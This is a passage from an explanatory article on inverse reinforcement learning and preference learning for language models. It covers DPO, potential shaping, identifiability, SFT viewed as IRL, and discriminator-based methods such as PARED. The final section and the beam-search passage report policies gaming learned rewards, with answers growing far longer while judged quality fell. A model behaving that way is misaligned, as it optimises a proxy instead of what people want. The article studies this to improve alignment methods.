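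DPO's implicit reward is α log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]. It depends on how much training changed an answer's probability, not on the probability itself. If the reference policy had given the rocket answer a probability of only 0.2, the best policy at α = 1 would give it about 0.43, so it would still be less likely than the other answer despite having the higher reward.

At each training step, DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It makes the largest changes when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. In tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov, Sharma and their co-authors found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, writing summaries and holding dialogue. Sun and van der Schaar's review cites later studies in which carefully tuned PPO did better. The two methods have the same ideal solution,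 but they can produce different models when data are limited and training is imperfect.

The second step of the derivation belongs to IRL because it solves the problem that Ng and Russell posed in 2000, which is to find the reward that would make a given policy optimal. IRL researchers invert an expert's policy to learn what the expert wants, whereas DPO inverts the language model's policy to avoid the need for a separate reward model. Information about what people want still enters through the Bradley–Terry formula, as in ordinary RLHF. DPO therefore inverts both the rule by which people choose between two answers and the rule by which the language model chooses among all possible answers.

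### Rewards for single tokens

The derivation above treats a whole answer as one action, while a language model produces it token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat the derivation for single tokens. They use the soft Bellman equations of Rust and Ziebart, with 1/α in the place of β, a discount factor of 1 and an extra term for the reference policy. If s is the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with that token added, the best policy satisfies

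α log[ π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the value of a state. Adding this up over all the tokens of an answer cancels every V except the one for the original request, because V is zero once the answer is complete. The sum is the answer's total reward minus V(request). Both answers in a comparison respond to the same request, so this last term also cancels, and the result is the DPO formula again.

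This version has a closer link to IRL. Under mild assumptions, reward functions for tokens and Q functions correspond one to one. Any language model is therefore the optimal policy for some reward, with its logits (the raw scores it turns into token probabilities) serving as Q. Converting between Q and the reward came from earlier work on imitation and IRL. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) had already applied this conversion to comparisons, while noting that such data differ significantly from the demonstrations used in IRL.

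It also suggests that a model trained only on judgements of whole answers could assign credit or blame to individual words. As an example, the 2024 paper takes a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduces two errors, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The model's implicit reward was low for the wrong words and changed little elsewhere. The example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how reliably the model does this. A token's implicit reward also includes V(s′) − V(s), the change in the value expected from the rest of the answer, so it is not simply the token's own reward.

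A second experiment used beam search, which generates text by keeping several partial answers and extending the most probable ones. If the theory is right, searching for probable text under a DPO model is equivalent to searching for text with a high reward. Keeping five partial answers rather than one raised the model's win rate by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 against summaries that people had preferred. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The paper attributes this to over-optimisation, meaning that the search found text that scored well on the learned reward without being better.

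### What separates the two problems

Although the equations are similar, the data are produced differently. In IRL, the expert produces the behaviour, whereas in the standard DPO procedure the language model produces both answers and the person only chooses between them. If neither answer mentions that the astronauts came home safely, the woman's choice can't show that she would have wanted it included. If she were writing the answer herself, she could include it. The company can also decide which pairs to show her, and so which differences it will learn about.

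Judging a chatbot answer, like judging a backflip, is also easier than producing one, and Sun and van der Schaar note that collecting full answers from users at scale is prohibitively expensive. A demonstration reflects the person's skill as well as their goals. Someone who writes a clumsy explanation may know that it is clumsy. Errors of judgement have different causes, such as careless reading, so there is no reason to expect the same β for judging and demonstrating. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning alone to the reward model's ability to guide the policy towards answers better than any in the demonstrations.

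The largest practical difference is the size of the option set. For a comparison, the denominator of the choice formula has two terms, and the reward model can calculate both. For a demonstration, it has a term for every possible trajectory. On a road map, Ziebart's algorithm can handle this by calculating how often a driver would use each stretch of road, because many routes share the same roads. Two answers that differ in one word remain different texts however they continue, so they never rejoin as routes do.

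IRL for language models therefore has to estimate the denominator, typically from answers that the model generates during training. Changing the estimated reward changes the policy and the answers it generates, so training has to alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. RLHF can fit its reward model once, on a fixed set of comparisons, before policy training begins. A similar normaliser, Z(x), appears in the formula for RLHF's best policy, but PPO doesn't need to calculate it and DPO cancels it. Estimating the reward is the same problem in IRL and RLHF when only two actions are possible, because IRL then compares the chosen action with a single alternative, as RLHF does.

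### Inferring a goal or predicting a choice?

Researchers disagree about whether to call RLHF a form of IRL. Sun and van der Schaar count both RLHF and DPO as IRL methods, because both infer an underlying objective from human feedback. Rawat treats RLHF and IRL separately. His survey of the forward problem, finding good policies, has a chapter on RLHF but leaves the inverse problem, inferring preferences from behaviour, to a companion survey. The disagreement is partly about terminology. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "RLHF" for any approach in which human feedback defines the objective, and acknowledges that researchers don't agree on the terms. "IRL" can be used just as broadly. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive even supervised fine-tuning as a special case of learning an implicit reward.

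Engineers fit a reward model by ordinary supervised learning, using labelled pairs, a loss function and held-out pairs for testing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the reward model as a "probabilistic preference predictor", and the DPO paper calls its objective a "simple classification loss". A choice model such as Bradley–Terry may not even be necessary. According to Sun and van der Schaar, an ordinary classifier trained to label preferred answers as good and rejected ones as bad can also rank answers correctly, and often does better than Bradley–Terry when the labels are noisy.

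Whether that is enough depends on how the company uses the scores. If it generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, only the order matters, and a classifier is enough. Policy training with a KL penalty also uses the distances between scores. In the example above, a gap of ln 3 gave the rocket answer a probability of 0.75 at α = 1. Doubling the gap would have raised that to 0.9 without changing the order of the two answers. We can infer the size of the gap from people's choices only if we assume something about the noise in those choices, and IRL makes the same kind of assumption about an expert.

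Policy training also applies the reward to answers that nobody has compared. A predictor can do well on new pairs of the kind it was trained on and still score these answers poorly. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action case, the estimated reward became more accurate on the differences in the data, but the policy stayed at least 0.1 short of the best. Held-out accuracy, such as the 72% that Ouyang and colleagues report, tests the reward model only as a predictor. Supervised learning therefore describes the fitting step accurately, but IRL better describes RLHF as a whole, because the company treats the result as a statement of what people want.

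## How much of a reward can demonstrations and comparisons reveal?

Even when the behavioural model is correct, several reward functions can fit the same choices equally well. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one of them. The analysis assumes that people choose exactly as the model describes. If they don't, the resulting errors add to any ambiguity that remains.

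### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell's zero reward fits every expert because it makes all actions tie for best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another kind, which is positive for whatever the expert did and zero for anything else. In a task without an end, such a reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

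*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and deals with it by adding its own rules for choosing among rewards. Its algorithms look for a reward that gives the observed behaviour a clear margin over the alternatives, and they favour small rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* describes. These rules exclude the zero reward, but no amount of behaviour could confirm that they pick the right reward.

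### Potential shaping in a corridor

One kind of ambiguity remains even when the expert sometimes makes mistakes. For example, a robot is in a corridor of three squares. In square 1 it can wait or step to square 2, and in square 2 it can step back or leave through square 3, which ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. The "exit reward" gives a reward of 10 for leaving and 0 for every other action.

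Now give each square s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for the final square. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, the robot's reward increases by the discounted potential of the square it enters minus the potential of the square it leaves. Suppose the potential Φ is −10 in square 1 and zero elsewhere. Leaving square 1 then adds 10 to the reward, entering it subtracts 9, and waiting there does both, for a net gain of 1.

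| Move | Exit reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in square 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Square 1 to square 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Square 2 back to square 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Square 2 to the exit | 10 | 10 |

Only one of the two columns rewards waiting, but the plans compared here differ in value by the same amounts under both. Under the exit reward, going straight from square 1 to the exit is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting one step first is worth 8.1. Under the shaped reward, both values are 10 higher, at 19 and 18.1, so the gap is still 0.9. In square 2, leaving is worth 10 and turning back is worth 8.1 under either reward.

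The logit rule depends only on these gaps. With β at 1, a robot that applies the rule to these values moves towards the exit 71% of the time from square 1 and 87% of the time from square 2, whichever reward it has. The soft Bellman equations give different percentages from the logit rule, but they too are the same for both rewards.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied potential shaping as a way to help a program learn faster. They proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from multiplying every reward by a positive number, it is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further knowledge of the environment. Suppose an engineer instead adds a bonus of 10 for reaching square 2 and subtracts nothing for going back. Moving back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever is then worth about 53,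 compared with 19 for leaving, so the robot never leaves. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reinforcement learning to bonuses of this sort.

### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward would leave each kind of data unchanged. The table gives the paper's main results, assuming β and the environment are known, and applies them to a robot that starts in square 1.

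| Unlimited data | What stays hidden | Tells the two corridor rewards apart? | Detects a doubling of all rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best | No | No |
| Logit demonstrations | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's chance outcomes | No | Yes |
| Logit comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every starting state, and the reward of steps that no run reaches | No | Yes |
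| Logit comparisons of fragments | The reward of impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments more | Yes | No |

Shaping adds the same 10 to every run that starts in square 1, so comparisons of whole trajectories can't separate the two corridor rewards, but comparisons of fragments can. For example, a person might compare a clip of the robot waiting in square 1 with a clip of it stepping back from square 2. Under the exit reward both clips earn 0, so the person picks each half the time. Under the shaped reward they earn 1 and −9, so the person nearly always picks the waiting. Comparisons of short clips, like those Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors, could therefore in principle reveal more than comparisons of complete chatbot answers, as long as people judge only the reward earned inside each clip.

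In the last row, perfect judges reveal less than judges who err as the logit model describes, because error-free choices show only the order of the options. Order isn't enough when outcomes involve chance. Suppose a perfect judge ranks outcome A above B and B above C. If one action leads to B for certain and another leads to A or C with equal chance, the better action depends on whether B is closer in value to A or to C, which the ranking doesn't show. Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons may not be enough even to work out the best policy in such environments. They add that the advantage of noisy judges depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

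### When the ambiguity does harm

An engineer who wants a robot for the same corridor can use either reward, since both send it to the exit. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise presents an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, as long as the environment stays the same, every reward that fits unlimited logit demonstrations ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Optimal demonstrations identify the best policies but usually not the order of the rest, which matters if the machine can't carry out the best ones.

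A change in the environment can remove this protection. If the company installs the inferred reward in a new robot with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot still leaves under the exit reward. Under the shaped reward it stays in square 1, because waiting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and leaving is worth only 19.9.

A change in the transitions can do similar damage. Suppose the discount factor stays at 0.9 but the floor becomes slippery, so that half of the robot's attempts to step from square 1 to square 2 fail. No step failed in the old corridor, so the old data don't constrain the reward for a failed step. If the shaped reward gives its 10 for the attempt even when the step fails, a robot in square 2 does better to turn back and keep attempting the step (worth about 28) than to leave (worth 10).

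Skalse and Abate show that even slight changes can have such effects. They measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently two rewards rank policies. After any change in the transitions, or in the discount factor when actions affect what happens next, two rewards that fitted the old demonstrations can differ by 1, the maximum. This is a worst case, and a learning algorithm that favours simple rewards might well settle on the exit reward. Restricting the candidate rewards helps only if the true reward is among them.

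*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives some idea of how often the problem arises. The experimenters took demonstrations from experts who discounted the future differently, and tried a range of guesses at their discount factors. With the full set of experts, only the true discount factors allowed a reward that reproduced everyone's behaviour. With only two experts in a toy domain, every guess yielded a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

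Deliberately varying the environment can remove the ambiguity. The corridor has four unknown rewards, one for each of two actions in two squares. The robot's behaviour provides only two numbers, its probability of moving towards the exit from each square, so one number per square remains free. Cao and colleagues prove that logit demonstrations always leave one free number per state. They also prove that a second set of demonstrations, by someone with the same reward but a different discount factor or sufficiently different transitions, can determine the reward up to a constant. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the corridor robot would step forward from square 1 about 52% of the time under the exit reward, but only about 29% of the time under the shaped reward.

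*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for when two environments are enough. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who can freely redesign a maze needs only a few designs to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. In practice the environments also need to differ substantially, because if they are nearly alike, small errors in the recorded probabilities become large errors in the reward. A reward that only reproduces old choices may not be enough for economists who use those choices to predict the response to a new tax.

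### Does it matter for text?

A language model's transitions are fixed and deterministic, so the reward can't be divided among chance outcomes, and potential shaping is the main ambiguity left. With a discount factor of 1, shaping moves reward between the tokens of an answer and changes the total only by an amount that depends on the request. The token-level version of DPO has the same property.

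Unlimited logit demonstrations and unlimited comparisons would therefore both reveal the total reward of every answer to a text request, up to a constant for each request. The constant doesn't matter in policy training, which compares answers to the same request, but it would matter if a company compared scores across requests. A score of 5 for an explanation of the moon landing and 3 for an answer about tax doesn't show that the explanation is better. Scores for single tokens are even less certain, and a developer who adds them up to judge a half-finished answer may be measuring the potential.

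The environment can still change in two ways. First, a new kind of request puts the model in states that the data didn't cover. Skalse and colleagues point out that the learned reward in those states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. Second, when a model holds a conversation or works as an agent, the next state includes a user's reply, a web page or a program's output. These do involve chance, and they can change after training, so the problems from the corridor example apply here too.

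### Why combine demonstrations and comparisons?

Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of data together narrow down the reward further than either alone if each rules out rewards that the other does not. In a single environment, however, most kinds of data leave much the same ambiguity, as logit demonstrations and whole-trajectory comparisons do in the corridor. The stronger reason to combine them is that real data cover only some of the possible answers or runs of a video game, and it matters which ones.

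In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons for nine Atari games. Their program first learned to imitate human players. People then compared clips of its play, and the program trained on a reward model fitted to their choices, without seeing the game's score. In seven of the games it beat a program that only imitated, and in two it outplayed humans.

A program trained to imitate a mediocre player is normally mediocre too. T-REX, a method from 2019, avoided this by learning a reward from ranked demonstrations. It cut snippets from pairs of demonstrations and fitted the reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as preferred. If runs that scored 300 differ from runs that scored 200 mainly in how far the player got, the learned reward favours getting further still. On Atari games and simulated robots, programs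 trained on this reward often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. Because the method extrapolates, it works only if the differences between poor and fair play also distinguish fair play from good play.

### A rationality parameter for each kind of feedback

The value of β hardly matters when all the data are of one kind. Skalse and Abate prove that the logit model tolerates a wrong β, which rescales the reward but leaves the ranking of policies intact. With two kinds of data, the ratio between their βs matters. Suppose the true gap in value between two options is 1.10. People who compare the options have a β of 1 and pick the better one 75% of the time, while people who demonstrate have a β of 2 and pick it 90% of the time. An analyst who pools equal amounts of both and assumes that β is 1 throughout sees the better option chosen 82.5% of the time and infers a gap of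 1.55. An analyst who fits each kind separately finds that the gap implied by the demonstrations is twice the gap implied by the comparisons, and learns that the demonstrators' β is twice as high.

Jeon and colleagues had already allowed each kind of feedback its own β. In 2023 Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues tested whether it is worth estimating these values from data instead of assuming a default, using simulations and a study with human participants. Estimating them gave better rewards, even when people departed from the logit model in systematic ways. Overestimating β was especially damaging, which makes sense because the algorithm then treats mistakes as deliberate choices. They also found that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations when people act very badly, even when both have the same β.

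### A test with both kinds at once

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, describe the usual procedure as training on demonstrations, then refining with comparisons. They object that the program may forget information found only in the demonstrations. Their method, LEOPARD, uses both throughout training. It also avoids the enormous sum over all possible trajectories that IRL requires, because it treats a demonstration as preferred only to the behaviour the program has produced so far. As the program improves, LEOPARD adds its new attempts to the rejected options. Each piece of feedback can have its own β. The method can also learn from ranked demonstrations and from examples of what to avoid.

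Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks: making two different robots run (Half Cheetah and Ant), landing a spacecraft, and crossing a grid beside a cliff. A program supplied comparisons with logit noise, and agents trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations, so no humans took part. The table shows the true reward at the end of training, averaged over 16 runs. Higher is better. "Half of each" means half as many comparisons and half as many demonstrations as in the rows with a single kind of feedback.

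| Feedback and method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, LEOPARD | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Demonstrations, LEOPARD | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Half of each, LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Half of each, demonstrations first | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

Using demonstrations and comparisons together was far better than using them in sequence, even though the last row shows the best of four training settings for each task. The Cliff Walking figures leave out runs with extremely low scores, including seven of the 16 behind the last row, so they need some caution. The case for mixing demonstrations and comparisons at all is weaker, because half of each did not clearly beat demonstrations alone on any task, given the variation between runs. Adding examples of what to avoid to the good demonstrations raised the Cliff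 Walking score to 883 but cut the Ant score to 754.

The differences between tasks are more informative than the averages. On Half Cheetah, comparisons alone did about as well as demonstrations. A flailing robot sometimes moves forward, and a judge can reward the clips in which it does. On Cliff Walking, the walker loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the goal, and a run lasts 250 steps, so a score of −252 is about what it gets by avoiding the cliff but never reaching the goal. The simulated judge already favoured clips that were closer to the goal, but it could only choose among the walks it saw. Comparisons rank what a program's policy already produces, so they become useful once some of its attempts are worth preferring. A demonstration can show the program what to do when it would be unlikely to find the way itself.

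## Can language models be aligned from demonstrations alone?

If demonstrations held enough information about the reward, companies that train chatbots could do without comparisons. A company would need only the woman's own explanation of the moon landing, not her choice between two explanations written by its model. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to extract a reward from demonstrations with IRL. Most of them hope to beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is itself a form of IRL.

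### How supervised fine-tuning infers a reward

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove the equivalence by starting from inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), an IRL method from 2021. Many IRL methods guess a reward, work out the policy that suits it, and revise the guess. IQ-Learn searches for Q, the value of an action, instead. Each candidate Q determines a policy through the logit rule and, for text without discounting, a reward through the soft Bellman equation: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′). IQ-Learn chooses the Q that maximises the average, over all demonstrations, of

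Σ_t [ Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) ] − V(s_0).

The sum is the total reward that Q implies for the demonstrated answer, and V(s_0) is the value of the request before the answer begins. The objective therefore favours rewards under which the demonstrated answer scores well relative to other possible answers.

With β at 1, this reduces to the SFT objective in three steps.

1. **Add and subtract V(s_t) in each term.** The term becomes [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] + [V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})].
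2. **Add up the second brackets.** Neighbouring values cancel along the answer, which leaves V(s_0) minus the value of the finished text. The finished text has a value of zero, because there is no more reward to earn, and V(s_0) cancels the −V(s_0) at the end of the objective.
3. **Apply the logit rule.** Under this rule Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) equals log π(a_t | s_t), so only the sum of these logarithms remains. That is the log-probability of the demonstrated answer, which is exactly what SFT maximises.

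For example, suppose an answer has two tokens and the model has two candidates for each. The candidates' logits are 2 and 1 for the first token and 1 and 0 for the second, and the woman wrote the candidate with the higher logit both times. The value of the request is log(e² + e¹) = 2.313, and the value after her first token is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313. Her tokens have implied rewards of 2 − 1.313 = 0.687 and 1 − 0 = 1, which total 1.687. Subtracting the value of the request gives −0.626. This equals the log-probability of her answer, because the model gave each of her two tokens a probability of 73.1%, whose logarithm is −0.313.

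The equivalence explains how SFT avoids computing the enormous sum over all possible answers that appears in maximum-entropy IRL. V(s_0) is the logarithm of that sum. A language model normalises its probabilities over the vocabulary at every token, and the product of these small sums along the answer replaces the large one. A separate reward model has no built-in normaliser.

The proof requires deterministic transitions, no discounting and no penalty on the size of the rewards. IRL methods often include such a penalty, but the terms no longer cancel with either a penalty or discounting. Interpreting the result as what the woman wants also requires a behavioural model in which she writes each token with the probability given by the logit rule, although an engineer can run SFT without believing this.

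### A reward for every token

Since the logits act as Q, the log-probability that the fine-tuned model gives a token equals the token's reward plus V(s′) − V(s), a case of potential shaping. Li and colleagues propose using this log-probability as a reward for further training, but it is of little use in its raw form. With an equally weighted entropy bonus, the best policy is the fine-tuned model itself, so further training changes nothing. Without the bonus, training favours short answers, because every log-probability is negative or zero. At an average of −0.3 per token, an answer of 10 tokens scores −3 and an answer of 100 tokens scores −30.

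Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s).

A token's reward is ln 2, or about 0.69, if its probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second half of SFT, and zero if its probability stayed at 0.9. In one example, the team altered a correct answer about overtime pay so that five hours at 1.2 times a $10 wage became "5 × 2.2 × 10". The reward was low at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens.

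The team fine-tuned (SFT) four pretrained models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public dataset that includes answers written by language models. They then trained each model further on the new reward, using the same requests. GPT-4o judged the resulting models' answers better than the SFT models' in 55% to 67% of cases across three benchmarks, with ties counted as half. Without the halfway baseline, the figure fell to between 40% and 51%, so the extra training did nothing or made the model worse. Giving the whole reward at the end of the answer was also less effective than giving it token by token, and made one of the four models worse than its SFT version.

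These gains don't require any new information about what people want. If the KL penalty measures distance from the fine-tuned model, the best policy for the new reward is proportional to π_SFT · (π_SFT / π_half)^(1/α), which continues in the direction SFT was already going. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the second half of SFT raised the probability of one of them from 50% to 60%. With α at 1, training on the new reward raises it to 69%. This helps if the second half of SFT mostly improved the model, but it would also magnify any bad habits the model was picking up. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the inferred reward is bounded by the error in the policy, but this doesn't establish that the reward used here is safe to build on, because the proof assumes a strong penalty on large rewards and the equivalence with SFT assumes there is none.

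### What can a separate reward add?

If SFT and IRL can optimise the same objective on the same data, a separate reward model seems to have nothing to add. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) raises this puzzle about fine-tuning in general. A reward model can't hold more information about people than the data it was fitted to, and answers sampled from the language model contain no human judgement. The paper proves that fitting a reward and then training a policy on it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, provided that reward models and policies can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum.

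They prove a similar result for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which learns from demonstrations by treating each one as preferred to an answer the model has just written. In a simplified, linear version of SPIN, the average update is identical to SFT's. Yet in Li and colleagues' tests, the judge preferred models trained with ordinary SPIN to SFT models in 51% to 59% of cases. Other comparisons of the two approaches usually also favour the more elaborate one, so something the theorems leave out must matter.

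Training on the model's own samples may help. During SFT the model always continues an expert's text, but in use it continues its own. A bad token can lead it into text unlike any demonstration, where it makes more mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites theory in which the resulting error can grow with the square of the answer's length. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by training the model on its own text. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason reinforcement learning helps. A driver who drifts out of lane can learn to steer back, but a language model can't delete a token, so it has less to learn from its mistakes unless it can write a correction.

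To look for the cause, they trained language models to summarise, using human comparisons rather than demonstrations. One version ran DPO directly on the comparisons. The other fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 of the language model's own summaries for each post, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model, optimiser and optimiser settings. The second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, both with all the comparisons and with a small fraction of them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used in training made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that a model's own samples are valuable in themselves.

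Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, which is that judging an output is often simpler than producing one. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn what a good summary looks like, but not how to write one for every post. The reward model learns the simpler rule, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size as the language model.

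The explanation also predicts when the advantage should disappear, and two such cases were tested. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which made writing them hardly more complex than judging them, and the extra stage improved results by about one percentage point at most. In the second, summaries were scored by their overlap with a human-written reference. A judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out, so the explanation predicts no advantage, and the extra stage produced none. Two null results on one kind of task are not conclusive, but few of the rival explanations predict them. The advantage should also disappear with unlimited data, because the data would then determine the right policy directly.

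A designer can go further and restrict the reward to a few chosen properties, such as helpfulness and length. This adds information, because the designer has decided which differences between answers could matter. But if the list omits an important property, no number of demonstrations will add it to the reward.

### Telling experts from models

With an explicit reward r and a KL penalty of strength α, the direction in which to change the reward so that its best policy makes the demonstrations more likely is

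(1/α) · [ average of ∇r over the demonstrations − average of ∇r over the policy's own answers ],

where ∇r is the gradient of r, the direction that raises an answer's reward fastest. The update raises the reward of what experts wrote and lowers the reward of what the model writes. Zeng, Liu and colleagues alternate this step with a step of policy training. They applied the method to a model with 1 billion parameters that summarised posts and to a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and in both cases ChatGPT, as judge, preferred its answers to those of SFT and SPIN.

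Adversarial IRL treats the same contrast as a classification problem. A discriminator learns to distinguish expert answers from the model's, while the model is rewarded for answers that the discriminator classifies as an expert's. The two keep training against each other. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, in 2016. If experts give an answer with probability p_E and the model gives it with probability p_π, the ideal discriminator assigns a probability of p_E / (p_E + p_π) that the answer came from an expert. For an answer that experts give 30% of the time and the model gives 10% of the time, this probability is 0.75. It falls to 0.5 when the model gives the answer as often as experts do, which leaves no difference for training to correct.

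The formula looks like Bradley and Terry's, but the label records who wrote the answer rather than which answer is better. If the woman writes "colour" and the model writes "color", the discriminator will reward British spelling. In 2024, Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar tried to reduce this risk by having their discriminator compare answers from a model before and after SFT, so that a language model had written both kinds. They then kept the discriminator fixed and used it to pick the best of several answers, leaving repeated adversarial training for later work. In the same year, Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues studied IRL at larger scale as an alternative to ordinary SFT, and Swamy and colleagues count that study among those in which interactive training performed better. DR-IRL, a method from 2025, applies IRL to safety by fitting a separate reward model for each of several categories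 of harmful request.

### PARED and its eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, combine adversarial training with a deliberately small reward. Their method is called PARED, short for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations. It describes each answer by eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, each from 1 to 10, which another language model (Gemma 3 27B) assigns;
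- the shares of five topics, which a statistical method finds in the words of the answers;
- the length in tokens.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on 44 terms (these features, their squares and their pairwise products), so an engineer can see what it rewards. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the discriminator gives to "expert". During policy training, the team keeps refitting the discriminator on the model's recent answers.

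GPT-5.1, rather than people, wrote the demonstrations. It answered 2,000 requests twice, once for adults and once for children, for a total of 4,000 demonstrations. The team used these to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged answers to 400 new requests for each audience. It compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the team discarded the pair if the verdict changed. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model.

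| Demonstrations | Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| 4,000 | DPO | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| 4,000 | PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| 4,000 | SFT, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| 4,000 | SFT, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| 500 | SFT | 46.9% | 68.6% | 57.9% |
| 500 | PARED | 68.2% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| 500 | SFT, then PARED | 57.8% | 72.8% | 65.5% |

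With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED did worse than SFT when it replaced SFT, but better than SFT alone when it followed SFT. With 500, it did better than SFT alone in both cases. DPO is the natural comparison, since it can use the same data by treating GPT-5.1's answers as preferred to Qwen's. When DPO followed SFT, its win rate came within four points of PARED's, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly (79 to 85% for DPO, 83 to 88% for PARED). DPO also trained on a fixed set of saved answers, whereas PARED kept sampling new ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of an explicit reward. Every win rate is against the original Qwen model, and the trained Qwen models in the table were not compared directly with each other.

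The helpfulness and harmlessness scores also depend on another model's standard for a good answer. To see how much of the gain came from those scores, Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen to maximise their average, with no discriminator. Starting from the original model, this did as well as PARED (72.4%). Starting from the SFT model, it reached only 73.8%, worse than SFT alone. For Qwen, then, the demonstrations added information about how to combine the features. With Gemma 3 4B, another small model, SFT followed by training on the two scores did better than SFT followed by PARED (75.9% against 61.8%).

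It is also unclear whether PARED works by bringing the model closer to the experts. When training started from the original Qwen model, the distance between its features and those of the demonstrations fell by about 69%. When training started from the SFT model, which gave the best win rate, the distance roughly tripled. In that case, the win rate rose as the answers became less like the demonstrations by this measure.

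Choosing among finished answers gave a smaller gain. The team fitted a discriminator to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of another model, GPT-OSS-20B. Given one answer from each, it scored GPT-5.1's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge preferred its choice to a random one only 58% of the time, and for adults the result was compatible with no benefit. The discriminator had been fitted to distinguish two models, which is a different task from ranking answers by one model. The 16 answers were also similar, which left less to choose between.

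### When the model games the discriminator

A discriminator is only an estimate, so a policy can over-optimise it like any other learned reward. PARED's named features made one case easy to diagnose. The first discriminator rewarded length, since the demonstrations tended to be longer than the model's answers. When the team froze it and trained the SFT model against it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the frozen discriminator scored the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own about 92% of the time, but the win rate against the original model had fallen from 79.0% to 58.1%.

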